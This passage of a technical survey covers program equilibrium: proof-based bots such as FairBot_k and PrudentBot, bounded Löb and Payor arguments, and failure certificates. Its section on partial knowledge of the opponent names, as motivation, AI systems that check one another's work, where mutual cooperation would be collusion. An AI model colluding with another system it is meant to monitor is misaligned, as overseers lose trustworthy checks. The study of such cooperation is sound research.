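The payoffs ignore the computation needed to search for proofs. In the final populations, FairBot_k, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all earn exactly 2, so even a small deduction for searching would make FairBot_k's share shrink until DefectBot or OBot could profit. The study doesn't test this. It also covers only one set of programs, so it doesn't answer Critch and colleagues' question about general conditions.

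### Partial knowledge of the opponent

In all of these matches, each program reads its opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have less information about their opponents. Their motivating case is AI systems that check one another's work. Mutual cooperation between such systems would be collusion, and each system may have only rough information about the other.

In this version, a program receives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs. It works out which of them it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α. α measures how cautious the program is. *Transparency* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

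The information comes in two forms, which make it hard to tell apart programs with similar behavior and programs with similar code, respectively. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
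| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.8 and with information about behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 changes the outcome from mutual defection in every equilibrium to full cooperation in every simulated population.

Programs that require certainty (α = 1) need full transparency to cooperate. At any lower level of transparency, the list gives each of the eight programs a nonzero probability. Every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of the eight, so its total never reaches 1 and it always defects.

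A less cautious FairBot_k can cooperate with less information, but it can also be exploited. Its proofs are about the programs on its list, and its actual opponent may be one of those it would have defected against. These thresholds also depend on the assumption about undecided matches. Under the other assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

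### Cooperation by simulation

If two programs each simulate the other before acting, neither finishes. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's code with its own code as input and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chain ends after about 1/ε runs on average. The last run outputs "cooperate", and each earlier run copies this, so both programs cooperate.

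The drawback is that the program also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. A player who switches to DefectBot then gets 1 + 3ε on average. The pair is a program equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3, because this average is then no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

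The note also proves that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot proves that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates without simulating it. So a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make it cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs cooperate.

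Oesterheld proved this for the case with no limit on proof length. The same two steps work for FairBot_k, whose proofs are limited to k symbols, and they give the premise of the bounded Löb theorem. So the result should hold for large k, provided that S can reason about the random choice. The note handles the random choice by treating the random bits as an extra input.

PrudentBot does not cooperate with the simulating program, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the simulating program defects only with probability 1 − ε. A slightly modified PrudentBot that accepts any probability of defection of at least θ will cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

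Simulating an opponent usually takes much less computation than searching through every possible proof, but not when the opponent is FairBot_k, because simulating FairBot_k means running its whole search. In the interview, Filan points out that the simulating programs take longer as ε gets smaller, whereas the work of finding a Löb-style proof doesn't depend on ε.

The search also doesn't have to go through the strings in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues note that the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two FairBots using a practical search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer. The same open problem includes how much the two programs could differ before such a shortcut stopped working.

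## Programs that depend on proving that a search fails

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with its own copy, but to defect against CooperateBot and so gain the extra point that FairBot gives up by cooperating. PrudentBot distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot by proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof finds nothing, and it is hard for a proof system to prove this about its own proofs. When proofs have a length limit, PrudentBot's behavior depends on how long such a proof has to be, and nobody knows this length for the simplest limited version of PrudentBot.

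### PrudentBot with unlimited proofs

Let PA be Peano Arithmetic, and let PA+1 be PA with an extra axiom saying that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. Barasz and colleagues show that some test of the opponent against a third program is necessary. Among programs whose choice depends only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour, any that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot without such a test also cooperates with CooperateBot.

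FairBot passes the second check. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. The extra axiom of PA+1 rules this out, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency.

Since FairBot passes the second check, PrudentBot cooperates with it if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. Mutual cooperation then follows from Löb's theorem, as it does for two FairBots. The same argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If the second check used PA instead of PA+1, two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

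Even PA+1 is too weak to prove that some opponents defect against DefectBot. A comment under the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot without proving its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues point out that running the second check in a still stronger system would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

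### Why failure certificates are long

Suppose that every search has a budget of k symbols. A *failure certificate* is a proof in S that a search with a given budget finds nothing. Every failed search has a certificate that checks every string of up to k symbols. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are more than 50^k such strings, so this certificate is far longer than k symbols, but much shorter ones may exist.

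Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a certificate doesn't always fit within the search's own budget. AntiBot searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. If S is sound, the search therefore fails and AntiBot defects.

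So the sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. Adding a few lines to a certificate that the search fails would give a proof of this sentence. The certificate and those lines together must therefore be longer than k symbols.

This shows that some certificates are too long, but PrudentBot needs a particular one, a proof that FairBot_k finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The statement to be certified is nearly equivalent to Con(k), where Con(n) is the sentence of S expressing that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can disprove "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot_k" in O(lg k) symbols, so a proof of that sentence in k symbols would give a contradiction in slightly more than k. Conversely, a contradiction proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that a certificate of at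 most k symbols would let S prove Con(k − O(lg k)) in k + O((lg k)²) symbols.

The shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0, as the logician Harvey Friedman showed in unpublished work from 1979 and Pudlák showed in 1986. This is a limited version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If Con(n) had a very short proof, Gödel's argument would fit within n symbols in S, and S would be inconsistent.

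Pudlák also proved an upper bound that is polynomial in n. S can't define truth for all of its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given size. It can then prove that every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true, so the proof can't end in a contradiction. In 1987 Pudlák improved the lower bound to about n/(lg n)² and the upper bound to a constant times n, for suitable proof systems.

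These bounds leave open whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the *bounded consistency problem*. Since n lies between the two improved bounds, the answer could depend on constant factors, and therefore on how proofs in S are written. For example, a system without abbreviations may need a longer proof than one with them.

### PrudentBot with one budget

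The simplest limited PrudentBot runs both checks in S with the same budget k. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what it does for large k, both when the certificates it needs fit into k symbols and when they don't.

| Opponent | Certificates don't fit | Certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| FairBot_k | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| EBot | Only EBot cooperates | Both cooperate |
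| CupodBot(k) | Only CupodBot(k) cooperates | Both defect |
| CooperateBot | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Only CooperateBot cooperates |
| TitForTatBot | Both defect | Both defect |

If the certificates don't fit, PrudentBot still gains a point against CooperateBot, but it gets only 1 each against FairBot_k and a copy of itself, where FairBot_k would get 2. Whether or not the certificates fit, PrudentBot also loses TitForTatBot's cooperation, because TitForTatBot defects against any program that takes advantage of CooperateBot.

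Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a limited version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it does, since the program is easy to define. But PrudentBot was interesting because it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, and it is still unknown whether the limited version does too.

A related open problem from the 2022 paper is to find a version of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, that tracks the proof length at every □. These lengths matter for PrudentBot, because putting the same limit k on every □ turns a theorem about unlimited proofs into an open question. This doesn't contradict the 2014 claim that limited versions work "with the right parameters", because the two checks could have different limits.

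Other programs have the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairs among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on certificates. One of the nine is FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with FairBot_k, but only because its search fails, and FairBot_k may not be able to prove within its budget that the search fails. A programmer could easily avoid the problem here by having CupodTrollBot compare the two texts directly instead of searching for a proof.

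Another of the nine pairs CupodBot(k) with CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, both defect if CupodBot(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, and otherwise only CupodBot(k) cooperates. Critch and colleagues had left these three possibilities open, and Duclaux and colleagues showed that finding either proof would settle the bounded consistency problem.

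### Two ways to repair PrudentBot

It seems possible to get PrudentBot's intended behaviour by changing its second check, without solving the bounded consistency problem. The two repairs below seem to be unpublished, so they are arguments rather than established theorems.

One repair gives the second check a much larger budget, M(k), and leaves the first at k. S can prove that FairBot_k then passes the second check, without assuming its own consistency, because there are only two cases:

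- FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails. The list of all the strings it checked then gives a certificate whose length is roughly exponential in k.
- The search succeeds. S then has a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, and a short proof that it defects. So S is inconsistent and proves everything in slightly more than k symbols, including that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot.

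The second case never happens if S is sound, but S doesn't need to rule it out. In both cases the second check finds its proof, provided M(k) is a large enough exponential function of k. S can therefore prove, for all k at once, that a short proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that they do cooperate for large k.

PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy. The copy's larger search doesn't require an even longer certificate, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot as soon as its first check fails, and that check has a budget of only k. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a polynomial M(k) would be enough, if S can verify his construction for all k at once.

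This repair works only if M(k) is large compared with the *opponent's* budget. Suppose PrudentBot meets a FairBot whose budget m is so large that m^ε is well above M(k). By the lower bound on proofs of Con(n), the certificate is longer than M(k), so PrudentBot defects and FairBot does too.

The other repair keeps the stronger system from 2014 by letting a program run a limited search in S+1, which is S with the axiom that S is consistent. This axiom implies Con(n) for every n, so S+1 has a single general proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k, and specialising it to one k takes only O(lg k) symbols. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, which is true in their framework because every program there searches for proofs in S.

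The second check therefore succeeds within k symbols for large k. S can also prove this, and the bounded Löb theorem applies as before. An opponent with a much larger budget m is less of a problem, because the certificate grows only with lg m. The player relies on S being consistent, but the claim that FairBot_k is unexploitable already assumes that S is sound, which is stronger.

The closest published idea seems to be in a comment under the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, and the commenter says the idea is not properly vetted. The proposed program first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation. It then searches somewhat further for a proof that it could defect while its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds none. This design also uses two budgets, but the program cooperates *because* the longer search fails. A proof that it cooperates would have to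 show that this search fails, which brings back the original difficulty.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is not the only way to prove that programs of this kind cooperate. In the forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch presents a lemma by James Payor and uses it to prove cooperation within a group of programs:

> If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

The proof is short.

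1. S proves x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So S proves □x → □(□x → x), since a proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. Combining this with the premise, S proves □x → x.
4. Since S has a proof of □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the premise, S proves x.

Unlike the proof of the bounded Löb theorem, this one needs neither the self-referring sentence ψ nor inner necessitation.

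The corresponding program, the Payorian FairBot, cooperates if S proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". When it plays a copy of itself, Payor's lemma applies directly, so both cooperate. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that, with no limit on proof length, it behaves exactly like FairBot against every opponent.

With limited proofs, the program has two budgets. It searches proofs of up to j symbols for the sentence "if a proof of at most i symbols shows that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Both i and j can depend on k. Let x be the sentence that the program cooperates with its copy. The lemma's proof then becomes:

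1. For a given k, x → (□_i x → x) has a proof of O(lg k) symbols.
2. So if x has a proof of at most i symbols, then □_i x → x has one of at most i + O(lg k).
3. If j is at least this large, the program finds that proof and cooperates. So S proves □_i x → x, for all large k at once.
4. Specialising this general proof to one k takes O(lg k) symbols, which is less than j for large k. S can verify this as well.
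5. So S proves that the program finds the proof and cooperates, for all large k.

The outer budget j only has to exceed the inner budget i by some multiple of lg k. This argument doesn't use the proof expansion function E, so it would avoid the largest part of the Lean formalization. A comment under Critch's post suggests a bounded lemma of the same form, with a short inner proof and a long outer one, but doesn't work out the lengths.

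A program with these budgets may be exploitable. Its condition is an "if" sentence, which is true whenever its first half is false. If the program can prove that no proof of at most i symbols shows that it cooperates, it has proved its condition, and it cooperates without learning anything about its opponent. A commenter on Critch's post noticed this possibility. The problem doesn't arise with unlimited proofs, because S can't prove that a sentence has no proof at all unless S is inconsistent. But S can prove that a sentence has no proof up to a fixed length, as the discussion also notes.

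The commenters don't apply this to DefectBot, but the program cooperates with it for some choices of i and j. If i is 0, the first half of the sentence is always false, so the program cooperates with everyone. If j is exponentially larger than i, the program also cooperates with DefectBot. Either there is a proof of at most i symbols that it cooperates, or there is no such proof, and a list of all the strings up to that length proves the first half false within j symbols.

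If j is only slightly larger than i, the outcome depends on how long certificates are. A certificate that fits within j symbols would give a proof of Con(n), for n slightly below i, in about j symbols. If no such proof exists, the program correctly defects against DefectBot. So the Payorian FairBot is safe if certificates are long, but the PrudentBot with one budget cooperates with its copy only if certificates are short.

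Making the inner budget larger than the outer one removes the danger. Suppose i is at least E(j) plus a multiple of lg k, and the program finds its proof. S can then prove in at most E(j) symbols that this proof exists, and in a few more lines that the program cooperates, for a total of at most i symbols. The first half of the "if" sentence is therefore true, and by soundness the opponent cooperates.

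Another comment under Critch's post proposes a program with the budgets in this order, but makes the inner budget only a constant larger. This difference is too small for this argument, because proving that a proof exists takes more than a constant number of extra symbols. With a large enough inner budget, the program is unexploitable and still cooperates with its copy. But step 3 above no longer works, since j is now smaller than i, so proving that the two copies cooperate requires the bounded Löb theorem and inner necessitation.
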